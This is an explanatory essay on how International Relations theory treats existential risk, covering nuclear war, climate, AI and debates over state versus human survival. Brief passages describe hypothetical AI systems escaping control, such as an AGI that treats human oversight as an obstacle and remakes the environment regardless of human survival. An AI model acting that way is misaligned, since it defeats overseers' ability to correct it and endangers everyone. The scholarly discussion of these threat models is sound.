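# Existential Risk in International Relations Theory: Arguments and Objections

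## What existential risk means and what international relations theory studies

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. International Relations (IR) is the academic discipline that studies how states deal with one another, while "international relations" in lower case means those dealings. Some IR scholars argue that existential risks, above all nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence (AI), belong at the centre of the discipline. Others doubt that the idea is clear enough to use, or dislike the politics associated with it. The vocabulary of existential risk developed mostly among philosophers and natural scientists, separately from the vocabulary of IR, which developed among students of war and diplomacy.

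### Kinds of risk

The term "existential risk" goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risks* (2002) sorts dangers by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly they affect each person). For example, a stolen car is personal and endurable, while genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning the bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

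Risk in this sense depends on what people know at the time. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. It could not have done so, but nobody was sure of that then, so Bostrom counts the test as the first human-made existential risk.

Toby Ord, also an Oxford philosopher, defined existential risk more briefly in *The Precipice* (2020) as "a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's long term potential". Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the United Nations' disaster-risk office, note that Ord uses a separate term, existential catastrophe, for the destruction itself. Ord's definition also refers to humanity, while Bostrom's refers to intelligent life that began on Earth. If machines replaced people and then flourished, that would seem to be a catastrophe under Ord's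 definition but might not be under Bostrom's.

Both definitions depend on "potential", a term whose meaning is unclear. One of Bostrom's four types of existential disaster, the "crunch", is a future in which human life continues but never develops into "posthumanity". A peaceful and prosperous world of ordinary humans could therefore count as an existential disaster. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, trace the field's dominant approach partly to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome their present biological limits, which few foreign ministries would endorse. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks whether the loss that matters is of potential or of expected value. If a collapse left the survivors a one-in-a-hundred chance of ever rebuilding, humanity would keep its potential, but nearly all the expected value of its future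 would be lost.

Extinction risk, the risk that no humans remain, is narrower and more clearly defined than existential risk. Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, treat it as a subset of existential risk, which also includes irreversible social collapse and permanent enslavement to a malicious AI.

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great harm worldwide, from which humanity might recover. Writers have not agreed on how great the harm must be. Sundaram and Mani list several thresholds: 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of losses, the death of a tenth of the world's population, or the death of a quarter together with severe disruption of systems such as food supply. Covid-19 killed about 7 million people, or as many as 20 million on the upper estimates, so it may meet the lowest threshold but falls far short of the others. Even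 the 1918 influenza killed only about 5.4 per cent of humanity on the highest estimate. Most writers treat existential risks as the extreme end of this category.

In *Existential Security* (2020), Nathan Sears, an IR scholar who died in 2023, defined an "anthropogenic existential threat" as one that originates in human agency and could cause the collapse of civilisation at the least and human extinction at the most. Sears used "threat", the usual word in security studies, where Bostrom uses "risk". The definition excludes asteroids, which humans do not create, and does not require collapse to be permanent. A dark age of three centuries followed by recovery would therefore meet Sears's definition but not Bostrom's, which classes transitory dark ages as endurable risks. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, count the security policy framework Sears built on this definition among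 the first systematic attempts to connect security with existential risk.

### Five cases

| Case | A tenth of humanity dead? | Civilisation collapses? | Extinction or permanent loss of potential? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tactical nuclear strike | No | No | Only if it leads to a much larger war |
| India–Pakistan nuclear war | Disputed | Disputed | Widely doubted |
| Full US–Russia exchange | Yes, if global famine follows | Disputed | Disputed |
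| Severe warming | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed, mostly as an indirect cause |
| AI system beyond human control | Yes, in the feared scenario | Yes, in the feared scenario | Yes, in the feared scenario; its probability is disputed |

A tactical nuclear weapon is designed for battlefield use and usually has a short range. One strike could kill many people and would be the first use of a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but it would not be existential under any of the definitions. E-International Relations' *Why Existential Risks Matter in International Relations*, an essay from the first year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, argues that Vladimir Putin might prefer such a strike to capitulation or overthrow, and that a war between any two nuclear powers could escalate into a nuclear exchange that neither intended. The existential risk therefore depends on how likely one detonation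 is to lead to hundreds, which is a political question that IR can do more to answer than physics can.

Bostrom gave a nuclear war between India and Pakistan as an example of a catastrophe that is not an existential risk, because it would not permanently thwart humanity. Jebari and Adler likewise think that such a war, with present arsenals, would be unlikely to cause an extinction-level nuclear winter, the cooling that follows if burning cities send enough soot into the upper atmosphere to dim the sun for years. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) reports one estimate that the war could still kill more than 2 billion people, about a quarter of everyone alive, and a rival model with less soot and milder effects. A toll of 2 billion would meet even the strictest threshold for a global catastrophe. But that estimate is for scenarios with at least 250 warheads of 100 kilotons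 each, and it assumes that countries stop exporting food. With 100 much smaller bombs, the same modelling leaves about 255 million people without food.

Countries far from the fighting would suffer too. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates thousands of additional skin-cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia, far fewer than the estimated deaths from famine. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* makes the more worrying argument that even a "limited" exchange could set off failures in food, water, power and finance well beyond any blast zone. Under Sears's definition, the war counts as an existential risk if such failures could together cause civilisation to collapse, and the evidence does not settle whether they could.

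A full nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia is the hardest case. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate of more than 5 billion deaths but thinks such a war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Nuclear deterrence or nuclear collapse?*, argues that a nuclear war between great powers would cause civilisation to collapse and could break global society irreversibly.

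Part of this disagreement is about smoke. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate*, reports that researchers largely agree that large volumes of soot in the upper atmosphere would cause substantial global cooling, but disagree on whether that much would get there. University and civilian scientists generally find severe effects, while scientists at the US weapons laboratories doubt them. Ross attributes this split to institutional interests, which may be right but does not settle how high the smoke would rise. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a study ordered by the US Congress, includes a scenario with 2,000 warheads but does not predict its outcome. Uncertainty accumulates at every step from detonation through fire, smoke and climate to harvests and society, and the study does not cover fallout. Ross expects a UN scientific panel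 to publish its findings in 2027.

The rest of the disagreement is about recovery. Bostrom's and Ord's definitions count a famine that kills billions as an existential catastrophe only if the survivors could never rebuild. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, a contribution to the UN panel, stresses that the longer-term effects depend on how food systems adapt, which no climate model can predict. Bostrom allows for this uncertainty by counting a risk as existential if nobody can be sure humanity would survive and recover. That standard includes the US–Russia case, but it is low enough to include many other risks.

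Bostrom classed moderate warming as an endurable risk and runaway warming as a way the world could end. The dispute is about warming between these extremes. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that climate scientists have narrowed the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide to between 2.5 and 4°C, which makes the worst outcomes less probable. But in one model, low clouds break up at 1,300 parts per million of carbon dioxide, roughly three times today's level, which adds another 8°C; the modelers stress that this result is uncertain. Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill judge the direct risk of extinction very low, while Luke Kemp and colleagues reply that researchers have barely explored the worst cases. The essay in E-International Relations argues that failing harvests could sharpen conflicts until they end in total or nuclear war. That is plausible, but war would cause most of the deaths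 in that scenario, so anyone adding up risks has to avoid counting it under both climate and war.

The definitions are easier to apply to an AI system beyond human control. In Bostrom's early example, a superintelligence given a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks, which treats human oversight as an obstacle and remakes the environment without regard for whether people survive. That scenario is existential on every definition above. Escape from control alone would not make a scenario existential, since a weak system might do only limited damage.

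People disagree about whether advanced AI will cause an existential catastrophe. In a 2024 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent, depending on the wording, gave at least a one-in-ten chance that it would cause extinction or something equally bad. Many research leaders think such outcomes highly unlikely. Ord's estimate for this century is also about one in ten, but Sundaram and Mani report the criticism that his figures are subjective and make too little use of the evidence. There is no past frequency to estimate from, so the survey measures little more than informed opinion. Misuse of AI, in which humans still give the orders, is a different danger from loss of control. Benton (2026), in *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100*, reports that a Lancet commission of 37 experts ranked malicious use of AI alongside nuclear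 war at the top of 17 threats to health. Malicious use includes using AI to make bioweapons.

### States under anarchy

IR starts with states, the political bodies that claim final authority over a territory and the people in it. The field also studies international organisations, companies and armed groups, but its best-known theories begin from anarchy, a condition all states share. Jebari and Adler define anarchy in the standard way, as the absence of a supreme authority that can use coercion to resolve disputes or enforce law. Anarchy in this sense does not mean disorder, and Canada and the United States have peaceful relations under it.

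Self-help follows from this. A state under attack has no police to call, so it has to rely on its own arms and whatever allies it can find. Self-help leads to the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes to be safer make others feel less safe, and they respond in kind. Suppose a government builds missile defences purely for protection. Its rival fears that its own deterrent is weakening and builds more missiles. The first government now faces a larger arsenal than before, although neither side wanted to attack. The balance of power is the rough equality of strength that results when states check a stronger one by arming themselves or allying against it.

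Realists hold that anarchy itself drives world politics. In their view, states put security and survival first because no one else will protect them. States also watch relative power closely, so a treaty that makes both sides richer can still look like a bad deal to the side that gains less. Realists disagree over whether states want just enough power to be safe or as much as they can get.

Liberals, in a sense mostly unrelated to party politics, accept that anarchy exists but think its effects vary. They think it matters more how states govern themselves at home, how much they trade, and which international institutions they belong to. For instance, a state may risk signing an arms treaty if inspections would reveal the other side's cheating early enough.

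For constructivists, shared ideas shape what states want and whom they fear. Jebari and Adler mention honour and recognition as examples. Britain and France each have nuclear weapons that could devastate the other, yet neither plans for a war between them. Their history of friendship can explain this in a way that the number of warheads cannot.

Critical approaches include Marxist, feminist and postcolonial work. Scholars in these traditions suspect that concepts such as security serve some people at the expense of others while being presented as neutral, and they look to the hierarchies behind those concepts to explain what drives world politics. Considine (2025), in *Thinking through and beyond survival in a nuclear age*, questions even the assumption that survival is the self-evident goal of IR, because in the thermonuclear age survival has come to depend on the threat of total annihilation.

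### Four claims

The claim that existential risk matters to IR can mean at least four things, and someone who accepts one may have no reason to accept the next.

The *attention* claim is that the field should study existential risk more than it does. The E-International Relations essay makes this claim on the grounds that most discussion stays within moral and applied philosophy, while existential risk researchers and IR scholars have little to do with each other. This is a claim about priorities, but a search of journals and syllabuses could at least test its premise.

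The *explanation* claim is that IR theories should explain how states raise or lower the risk. Jebari and Adler sketch such an explanation by blaming rivalry between great powers for dangerous weapons programmes with poor safety. For example, the Soviet Union could produce up to 90 tons of weaponised smallpox, and its bioweapons programme accidentally released anthrax spores in 1979. In his dissertation, whose abstract appears in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, Sears finds that whether states take extraordinary action for the security of humankind depends largely on consensus or rivalry among the great powers. Such work can often use the concepts IR already has.

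The *revision* claim holds that those concepts are inadequate. Sears (2021), in *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats*, argues that humanity's capacity to destroy itself overturns established truths about security and survival. A realist could fully accept the attention and explanation claims but reject this one, treating nuclear winter as another danger for states to weigh under unchanged conditions of anarchy and self-help.

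The last claim, *duty*, is that IR scholars have an obligation to help prevent existential catastrophe. Findings about how states behave cannot establish this on their own, because it also requires a moral premise about what scholars owe to other people. The duty claim is also independent of whether IR theory needs revision. A scholar who thinks the old theories work well may feel obliged to use them to make nuclear war less likely, while one who wants to rebuild the discipline may think a scholar's job is only to understand international relations.

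## The argument that the discipline should take up existential risk

The essay in E-International Relations that makes the attention claim is by Brian Wong, who published it in October 2022 while a doctoral student in politics at Oxford. Wong does not number the steps, but the argument comes to this:

1. An existential catastrophe would be so bad that even a low probability of one deserves serious attention.
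2. Conflict and arms races between states are among the main causes of the risk.
3. Reducing the risk requires states to cooperate.
4. Conflict, arms races and cooperation between states are what IR scholars study.
5. IR scholars have paid existential risk too little attention.

Therefore IR scholars should take it up.

The conclusion also needs a premise that Wong leaves unstated, that more study would help. IR scholars could write about nuclear escalation for another fifty years without reducing the danger. Premise 4 makes it more likely that their work would be useful, since they already know the material, but doesn't guarantee it. Hardly anyone would dispute premise 4. The argument depends mostly on premises 1 and 5, and both can be partly checked with numbers.

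### The stakes for people alive today

Wong writes that existential risks deserve concern "not necessarily because of the probabilities with which they occur" but because of the scale of the destruction. Taken literally, this cannot be right, because a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction this century would amount to one expected death every 12,000 years, which IR scholars could safely ignore. Probability has to count too, and the simplest way to include it is to multiply it by the number of people who would die.

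The world has about 8.2 billion people, according to the US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026). A 0.1 per cent chance of extinction per century, spread evenly, is a 0.001 per cent chance each year, or an expected 82,000 deaths a year. A 1 per cent chance per century gives 820,000.

For comparison, organised violence killed around 244,600 people in 2025, according to the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's yearly release (*UCDP*, 2026). That figure includes deaths in wars involving states, fighting between armed groups such as drug cartels, and massacres of civilians. It was the second-worst year since the Rwandan genocide of 1994, so most recent years would give a lower figure for comparison.

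| Chance of extinction per century | Expected deaths per year | Compared with organised violence in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 8,200 | 3 per cent as many |
| 0.1% | 82,000 | A third as many |
| 0.3% | 246,000 | About the same |
| 1% | 820,000 | 3.4 times as many |
| 10% | 8.2 million | 34 times as many |

The expected toll of extinction equals the toll of all the world's wars if the probability of extinction is about 0.3 per cent per century, or one in 335. At 0.1 per cent, it is smaller than the toll of the war between Russia and Ukraine alone, which killed at least 94,700 people in 2025. At 1 per cent, it is far larger than the toll of all the world's wars. Premise 1 therefore depends on the probability, which nobody can estimate from past cases because humanity has never gone extinct.

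These figures are averages across the many possible futures in which nobody dies of this cause in a given year and the very few in which everyone does. They are best read as the expected number of deaths in the coming year, because most people alive today will die of something else before the century ends.

The calculation also applies to catastrophes short of extinction. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance per century of a war that kills 2 billion people, which is the disputed high estimate for a war between India and Pakistan. That adds 200,000 expected deaths a year, nearly as many as all organised violence causes. Someone who thinks humanity would always recover could therefore still accept most of premise 1.

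The calculation so far gives no weight to people not yet born. Shulman and Thornley make a similar case about public spending in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They argue that the kind of cost-benefit analysis governments already use is enough to justify much greater efforts against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters.

Longtermists, who hold that the effects of present actions on the far future matter enormously, also count the people who would never exist. If extinction prevented 100 billion future lives, and each counted as much as a present one, the break-even probability would fall from 0.3 per cent per century to about 0.02 per cent. With 10 trillion future lives it would fall to roughly one in 400,000, at which point almost any risk of extinction would outweigh almost any war. Shulman and Thornley object that this argument would have governments impose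 extreme burdens on people now for tiny reductions in risk, which democratic governments cannot do. Some philosophers also think extinction is worse than the sum of the deaths because it would end everything earlier generations had built and handed on. Wong's conclusion does not depend on any of these arguments, which matter most to people who think the probability of extinction is well below 0.3 per cent per century.

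Critics object that concern with remote dangers takes attention away from people who are dying now from war and poverty. The comparison with war also favours Wong, since poverty and preventable disease kill millions of people a year, and the break-even probability against them would be several per cent. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of doom distracts people in three online experiments with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain. According to a summary by DIZH, a digitalisation programme of Zurich's universities, participants who had read dramatic warnings about AI remained highly concerned about its present harms. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems.

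That is reassuring about public concern, but research takes time, and a scholar who spends a year on nuclear winter does not spend it on Sudan. The better answer to the objection is that work on existential risk and work on present harms overlap. A scholar who works out how to keep the war in Ukraine from spreading is working on both present deaths and nuclear risk. Where the two do not overlap, as with AI systems that do not yet exist, the objection keeps some force, and how much again depends on the probability of catastrophe.

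### The part states play

Premise 2 is strongest for nuclear war, since a full exchange needs at least two nuclear-armed states. Wong cites a model in which war between the United States and Russia lowers Earth's average surface temperature by 10°C. Conflicts between states have also become more common. Uppsala University counted eight in 2025, including one between India and Pakistan. That was up from two in 2023 and the most since its records began in 1946.

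Wong's case is weaker on AI. After describing the contest between the United States and China over computer chips, Wong warns of a race that ends in "irrevocable destruction to our digital and data infrastructure". People lived without such infrastructure until a few decades ago, and its loss would be existential only if it caused civilisation to collapse. Rivalry could lead to extinction more directly if governments racing to develop AI neglected safety, which would make an uncontrollable system more likely. States matter even less for engineered pandemics, which a small group or a laboratory accident could start.

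Existing IR theory has most to offer on the third premise, which concerns cooperation. Jenny Xiao, then a doctoral student in IR, made this case to the effective altruism movement in *International Cooperation Against Existential Risks* (2021). Members of the movement try to work out how to do the most good, and they have done much to popularise the idea of existential risk. Xiao advises them to "work with states as they are, not what we wish them to be".

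States as they now exist tend to face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two governments agree on safety rules for AI. Each would do best if it secretly broke the rules and got ahead while the other complied, and worst if it alone complied. Each therefore does better by breaking the rules whatever the other does, so both break them and end up worse off than if both had complied. Realists expect this to happen repeatedly.

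Liberals reply, as Xiao explains, that states deal with one another repeatedly. Each has a reason to cooperate, because its partner can answer cheating with cheating. States can also link issues, for instance by threatening higher tariffs if the other side breaks an arms treaty. International institutions make such threats easier to organise. Constructivists add that the payoffs themselves can change. In the nineteenth century, for example, great powers counted colonies among their national interests, but few governments would say so today. The constructivist Alexander Wendt distinguishes cultures of anarchy in which states see one another as enemies, rivals or friends.

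The liberal answer, that states can deter cheating by threatening to retaliate, works only if someone survives to retaliate. If cheating on an AI agreement produced a system that nobody could control, no one would be left to punish the cheater. Repeated interaction can still help deter the smaller violations that come before a catastrophe, such as refusing an inspection or concealing a test, provided that other states notice them in time.

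Xiao concludes from the theories that people who want to reduce existential risk should prefer measures that require states to give up little economic or military strength, try to change norms, and work through companies, laboratories and scientists, who have more freedom than diplomats. Xiao's example of a successful norm is the taboo against chemical weapons, which led to the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave states more to lose by using them. Preferring measures that demand little of states is sensible as tactics, but it would put aside large sacrifices such as nuclear abolition because they are politically difficult, and the least demanding measures may not reduce the risk most.

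IR also has more to contribute before a catastrophe than after one. A comment under Xiao's post describes several cases. If a pandemic killed half of humanity but left buildings and the climate intact, most states would survive and compete for food and oil, much as IR scholars would predict. If a nuclear war and the resulting nuclear winter killed nine people in ten, few working governments would remain, and IR theory would hardly apply.

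### How much attention IR scholars give the subject

No one appears to have counted how many articles in the leading IR journals deal with human extinction, nuclear catastrophe or the loss of control over AI, so there is no direct measure for premise 5. The closest evidence is on public health and climate change.

Much of the evidence comes from the Teaching, Research, and International Policy (TRIP) project at William & Mary, where student assistants sort the articles in twelve influential journals by topic. Cullen Hendrix analysed 8,710 articles from 1980 to 2017 in *Public Health Research in Mainstream International Relations Outlets* (2020), a post on the IR blog Duck of Minerva in the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic. Public health ranked last of 34 topics, with 0.5 per cent of the articles, or about 44 in 38 years. Environmental issues ranked fifth from last, with about five times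 as many. Nearly 8 per cent of the articles were about the IR discipline itself. Hendrix also found no articles explicitly about public health among 227 leading articles from graduate reading lists.

The share of IR articles about climate change depends on which journals are counted. *IR's Great Derangement* (2024), published in E-International Relations, reports a search of the 25 most-cited IR journals from 2017 to 2021 for "climate change", "global warming", "climate crisis" and "anthropocene". The author also read every abstract in four of the journals to check for articles the search had missed. Six per cent of articles matched, and three journals, including *World Politics*, had none. The highest shares were in two specialist journals, *Global Environmental Politics* (43 per cent) and *Marine Policy* (12 per cent), so the figure for general IR journals is probably lower. The paper also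 cites a count by Sending, Øverland and Hornburg of five top journals from 2015 to 2019, in which 0.77 per cent of articles were about climate change.

None of these counts separates extreme from moderate warming, so an article on how small states bargain at climate summits counts the same as one on the collapse of world agriculture. The share of articles that treat climate change as an existential risk must be even smaller, though nobody knows by how much.

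IR scholars do study nuclear war. *Nuclear Shibboleths* describes an "explosion" of recent scholarship on why states have not used nuclear weapons since 1945. Many of these studies use survey experiments to test two explanations, fear of retaliation and moral restraint. This work is plainly relevant to existential risk. But *Nuclear Shibboleths* is about why leaders hold back from a first strike, and a scholar can answer that question without considering what would survive a nuclear war.

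People who study nuclear war also seem to work apart from people who study existential risk. In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) collected all 3,437 documents, from any field, that mention "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk" in a large open database. The whole literature is small, at a little over 150 documents in 2023, up from about 10 in 2010. Jehn and colleagues grouped documents that cite the same works and found ten clusters, including AI, climate change and pandemics. Nuclear war did not form a cluster, although researchers have studied it for decades. A search of IR journals for the phrase "existential risk" would therefore miss most nuclear scholarship and make the neglect look worse than it is.

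IR scholars are now writing a good deal about AI. In *AI IR*, Baele, Bukhari and colleagues (2024) call the literature "thriving yet still fragmented". In *AI Technologies and International Relations*, Bode finds that it centres on the balance of power, disinformation, governance and ethics. Extinction is not one of these themes, though some work on governance and ethics may touch on it.

All this supports a common reply to Wong, that specialised subfields already do this work. *Historicizing Global Environmental Politics* (Falkner 2026) describes the study of environmental politics as a mature field that began in the 1970s and now has its own textbooks, handbooks and journals. Duck of Minerva readers had made the same point about health, saying that individual scholars had written a lot about it even if "IR as a field" had not. Hendrix agreed but replied that such work appears mostly outside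 the mainstream journals and graduate courses.

Specialist journals are enough if the aim is only for somebody competent to study climate treaties, but not if existential dangers should change how IR scholars think about security in general, because specialists mostly read one another. *Is IR going extinct?*, an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, makes this broader complaint. It argues that the discipline has no framework for extinction, whether of humans or of other species, which could be true however many articles IR scholars published. Existing subfields also cover the worst outcomes less well than the general subjects. Environmental politics has a well-established subfield, while the politics of human extinction has only a few scattered authors.

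### What IR scholars think, and what they work on

TRIP also polls IR scholars at American colleges and universities. *TRIP Snap Poll 19 Report* (Entringer Garcia Blanes, Peterson and colleagues, 2024) presents the results of its July 2024 poll, which 733 of the 5,146 scholars contacted answered. Fifty-three per cent of respondents rated climate change extremely important, the highest share for any of nine foreign policy issues in that year's presidential election and ahead of the war in Ukraine (46 per cent). Only 3 per cent gave environmental politics as their main area of research and fewer than 1 per cent gave global health, compared with 26 per cent for international security, the largest area.

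The gap is large, but part of it comes from the question, which asked what mattered to respondents in an election. Other wordings give very different results. Pew Research Center reports that eight in ten scholars in an earlier TRIP survey saw climate change as a major threat to the United States. Far fewer named it when TRIP asked in late 2017 for the three most important foreign policy issues. Arnett (2019), in *Are Scholars Neglecting Climate Change as a Foreign Policy Threat?*, calls them a majority, but the post's figures are 385 of 1,565, about a quarter.

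The polls do include questions about war between nuclear powers. In the 2024 poll, between a third and two-fifths of respondents put the chance of Russia using a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within two years at 20 per cent or more. The share was higher when the wording was "use" than when it was "detonate". *TRIP Snap Poll 22 Report* (Peterson, Powers and Tierney, 2025) covers a poll taken a year later, in which 726 scholars estimated the chance of war over the next decade. The average estimate was 29 per cent for war between the United States and China and 20 per cent for war between the United States and Russia.

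A full exchange between the United States and Russia might kill 5 billion people. If the chance of war is 20 per cent per decade, as the second of those answers suggests, the expected death toll equals that of all current organised violence even if only about one such war in 400 ends in a full exchange. The scholars' averages may well be too high, since people who are unsure often pick a number near the middle of a scale. But even if the true chance of war were a tenth of their figure, one full exchange in every 40 wars would be enough to match that toll. Many IR scholars ought to find premise 1 easy to accept, given their own forecasts.

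Neither poll asked about human extinction or AI, and neither listed existential risk as a research area, so a scholar who works on it full time would have had to tick "International/Global Security" or "Other". Response rates of about 14 per cent also limit the findings. The surveys show that many IR scholars worry about subjects on which few of them work, but they cannot show how many work on existential risk.

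### Explanations for the neglect

Xiao attributes the neglect to how IR scholars think about the national interest. First, even when they write about existential dangers, they ask what is at stake for each state. Xiao's example is Robert Jervis, a leading scholar of nuclear strategy, who argued that nuclear weapons make war unwinnable because the costs to both sides would be prohibitive. His argument leaves out the costs to humanity as a whole. Second, scholars and officials define the national interest narrowly, as military strength, alliances and favourable trade, which encourages short-term thinking. Third, a focus on states leaves little room for anyone else, even though some of the most promising contact between the United States and China on AI at the time was between a retired official and the head of a think tank.

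Milner, Peterson and colleagues (2020) provide survey evidence on the third reason in *Future of the International Order Survey (FIOS)*. They received answers from 2,021 IR scholars in 17 countries, and their report gives the response rate as 11.6 per cent in one place and 19.7 per cent in another. About 77 per cent agreed that states remain the primary actors in world politics. Scholars who hold this view can still study other actors, though, and half of the respondents expected private governance to become more important by 2025. Xiao's explanation also fits the order of the topics reasonably well. Security, the most state-centred subject, attracts the most scholars, and public health, where laboratories, companies and doctors matter a great deal, attracts very few.

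But a focus on states cannot explain why so little work on nuclear weapons deals with the possible end of civilisation, since nuclear weapons belong to states. Benoît Pelopidas, who founded a research programme on nuclear weapons at Sciences Po in Paris, offers another explanation in *Nuclear Weapons Scholarship as a Case of Self-Censorship in Security Studies* (2016). He argues that scholars of nuclear weapons are especially prone to self-censorship, by which he means setting themselves unnecessary limits on what they discuss. He thinks the habit is worse in this field than elsewhere because nuclear weapons put everyone at risk and secrecy makes it hard for citizens to hold anyone to account, so the public depends heavily on independent experts.

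Pelopidas had described how this happens two years earlier, in a piece that became PolicyBristol's *What is the nature of the responsibility of a nuclear scholar*. Nuclear scholars want to influence governments, so they offer answers that officials will find acceptable. They drop radical options and stop discussing the ethics of their recommendations. The debate narrows to deterrence and non-proliferation, which are only two possible responses to the vulnerability of whole societies to weapons against which there is no defence.

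Pelopidas thinks this is a mistake even for scholars who care only about influence. In the debate over banning nuclear tests, scientists kept to technical matters, hoping to gain authority with the US government. They gave up their arguments about fallout but did not gain the influence they wanted. Protest movements, by contrast, helped push the United States into three sets of arms control talks during the Cold War. By Pelopidas's standard, Xiao's advice to avoid proposals that demand large sacrifices from states is a small example of the same mistake.

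Self-censorship is difficult to prove because nobody can observe the articles scholars decided not to write. Funding is easier to trace, and Egeland and Pelopidas, in *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*, call for greater transparency about who funds nuclear policy analysis. Disclosure would help readers judge the work, but it would not reveal a scholar who avoids a subject simply to be taken seriously.

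*Rethinking the Bomb* (2019), an essay on nuclear weapons and American strategy, offers a more innocent explanation. It agrees that scholars know far less than they should about how the bomb shapes world politics, but attributes this less to a failing of scholarship than to steep barriers of method, language and moral judgement. Nobody can run an experiment on nuclear war, and nuclear weapons have been used in only one war. That would explain why journals publish so little on the aftermath of a large nuclear exchange, but not why scholars who write about deterrence, for which the evidence is also thin, are so reluctant to write about what happens if it fails. Some of the first people to write about the bomb did so willingly, starting with the vulnerability that Pelopidas wants scholars to return to.

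## State survival and human survival

The revision claim is that established ideas about security and survival no longer fit a world in which humanity can destroy itself. Nearly all IR theorists treat survival as basic, but they differ on what must survive, and the claim is a stronger objection to some of their theories than to others.

### Whose survival theorists mean

Considine traces the idea through the best-known writers in the discipline. Martin Wight, a British scholar, wrote in 1966 that "international theory is the theory of survival". He was contrasting it with political theory, in which revolution and civil war are extreme cases. Wight thought that the extreme case was the regular one in relations between states, and that nations constantly faced questions of existence or extinction.

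Hans Morgenthau, a German émigré who became a leading American realist, started from individuals, who he argued compete for power only once they have secured their lives. He thought the primary task of every political organisation was to protect "the biological survival of its members". On this view, a state matters because it keeps its citizens alive.

Kenneth Waltz, who founded structural realism with *Theory of International Politics* (1979), assumed that states put survival first, because a state can safely pursue other goals only after securing its existence. The realist John Mearsheimer explains in *Reckless States and Realism* that survival here means guarding sovereignty, which is very different from keeping citizens alive. The Soviet Union survived the Second World War as a state despite losing around 27 million people, then ceased to exist in 1991 with very few deaths.

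Even the constructivist Wendt, who argues that states learn their interests from one another, makes an exception for survival. In his account, before a state meets any other state, it already has a material body, meaning its apparatus of government, and a desire to preserve that body.

The IR scholar Jennifer Mitzen asks whether the body of a state is its territory, its citizens or sovereignty itself. Mitzen works on ontological security, which is a state's stable sense of its own identity. Scholars in this area argue that states sometimes put identity ahead of physical safety. A common example is Belgium's decision to fight the German army in 1914, when letting it through would have been much safer.

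For most of modern history these differences mattered little in practice. A government that kept enemy armies outside its borders protected its sovereignty, its territory and the lives of most of its people at the same time.

### The hydrogen bomb

That changed in the 1950s. The United States tested a thermonuclear device in 1952 and the Soviet Union tested one in 1953. The American stockpile grew from 832 weapons in 1952 to 12,305 in 1959, and by 1960 it had the explosive power of more than a million Hiroshima bombs. Both countries were also building missiles that could cross oceans in minutes and no army could stop.

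John Herz, the German-born political scientist who named the security dilemma, argued in *Rise and Demise of the Territorial State* (1957) that bombers and missiles undermined the state itself. In his account, people had accepted the authority of territorial states because a "hard shell" of defensible borders protected them. The new weapons could pass over that shell, so states could no longer provide the protection that had justified their authority.

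*Reclaiming nuclear politics* (Van Munster and Sylvest, 2014) groups Herz with the German philosopher Günther Anders, the American historian of technology and cities Lewis Mumford, and the British philosopher Bertrand Russell under the label "nuclear realism". The four never formed a school, and none of them used the label, but between about 1952 and 1963 they all concluded that nuclear weapons were incompatible with the ways states had always managed their conflicts.

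Herz thought that the balance of power had worked best in eighteenth-century Europe, when Britain could shift its support to the weaker side. With only two superpowers, no state could play that role. Diplomats had also relied on the threat of war when talks failed. Russell argued that once war meant mutual destruction, the threat became a bluff, and the side that seemed mad enough to carry it out had the advantage. War had lost its purpose too because, Anders argued, the bomb is so powerful that it destroys whatever end it could serve.

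Strategists replied that the weapons existed to prevent war. Russell compared this policy of deterrence to chicken, a game in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Each round may end safely, but people who keep playing will probably crash. If deterrence had a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, it would have a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once in a century. Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, borrowed the comparison a year later but concluded that a player should commit in advance to not swerving.

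Herz was more sympathetic to deterrence, and both he and Russell admitted that it had worked so far. But deterrence required leaders to read one another's intentions correctly, under pressure, for as long as the weapons existed. Herz thought that only a strict policy of nuclear retaliation for nuclear attack had any chance of working.

Anders wrote that after the death camps "all men are mortal" had become "all men are exterminable", and that the hydrogen bomb had made mankind as a whole exterminable. The four therefore wanted security for humanity rather than for any one nation. Russell called for a world government. Herz thought that new institutions could come only after the superpowers had stepped back from the brink and people had learned to see mankind as one group. Van Munster and Sylvest find these proposals somewhat disappointing compared with the criticism that led to them.

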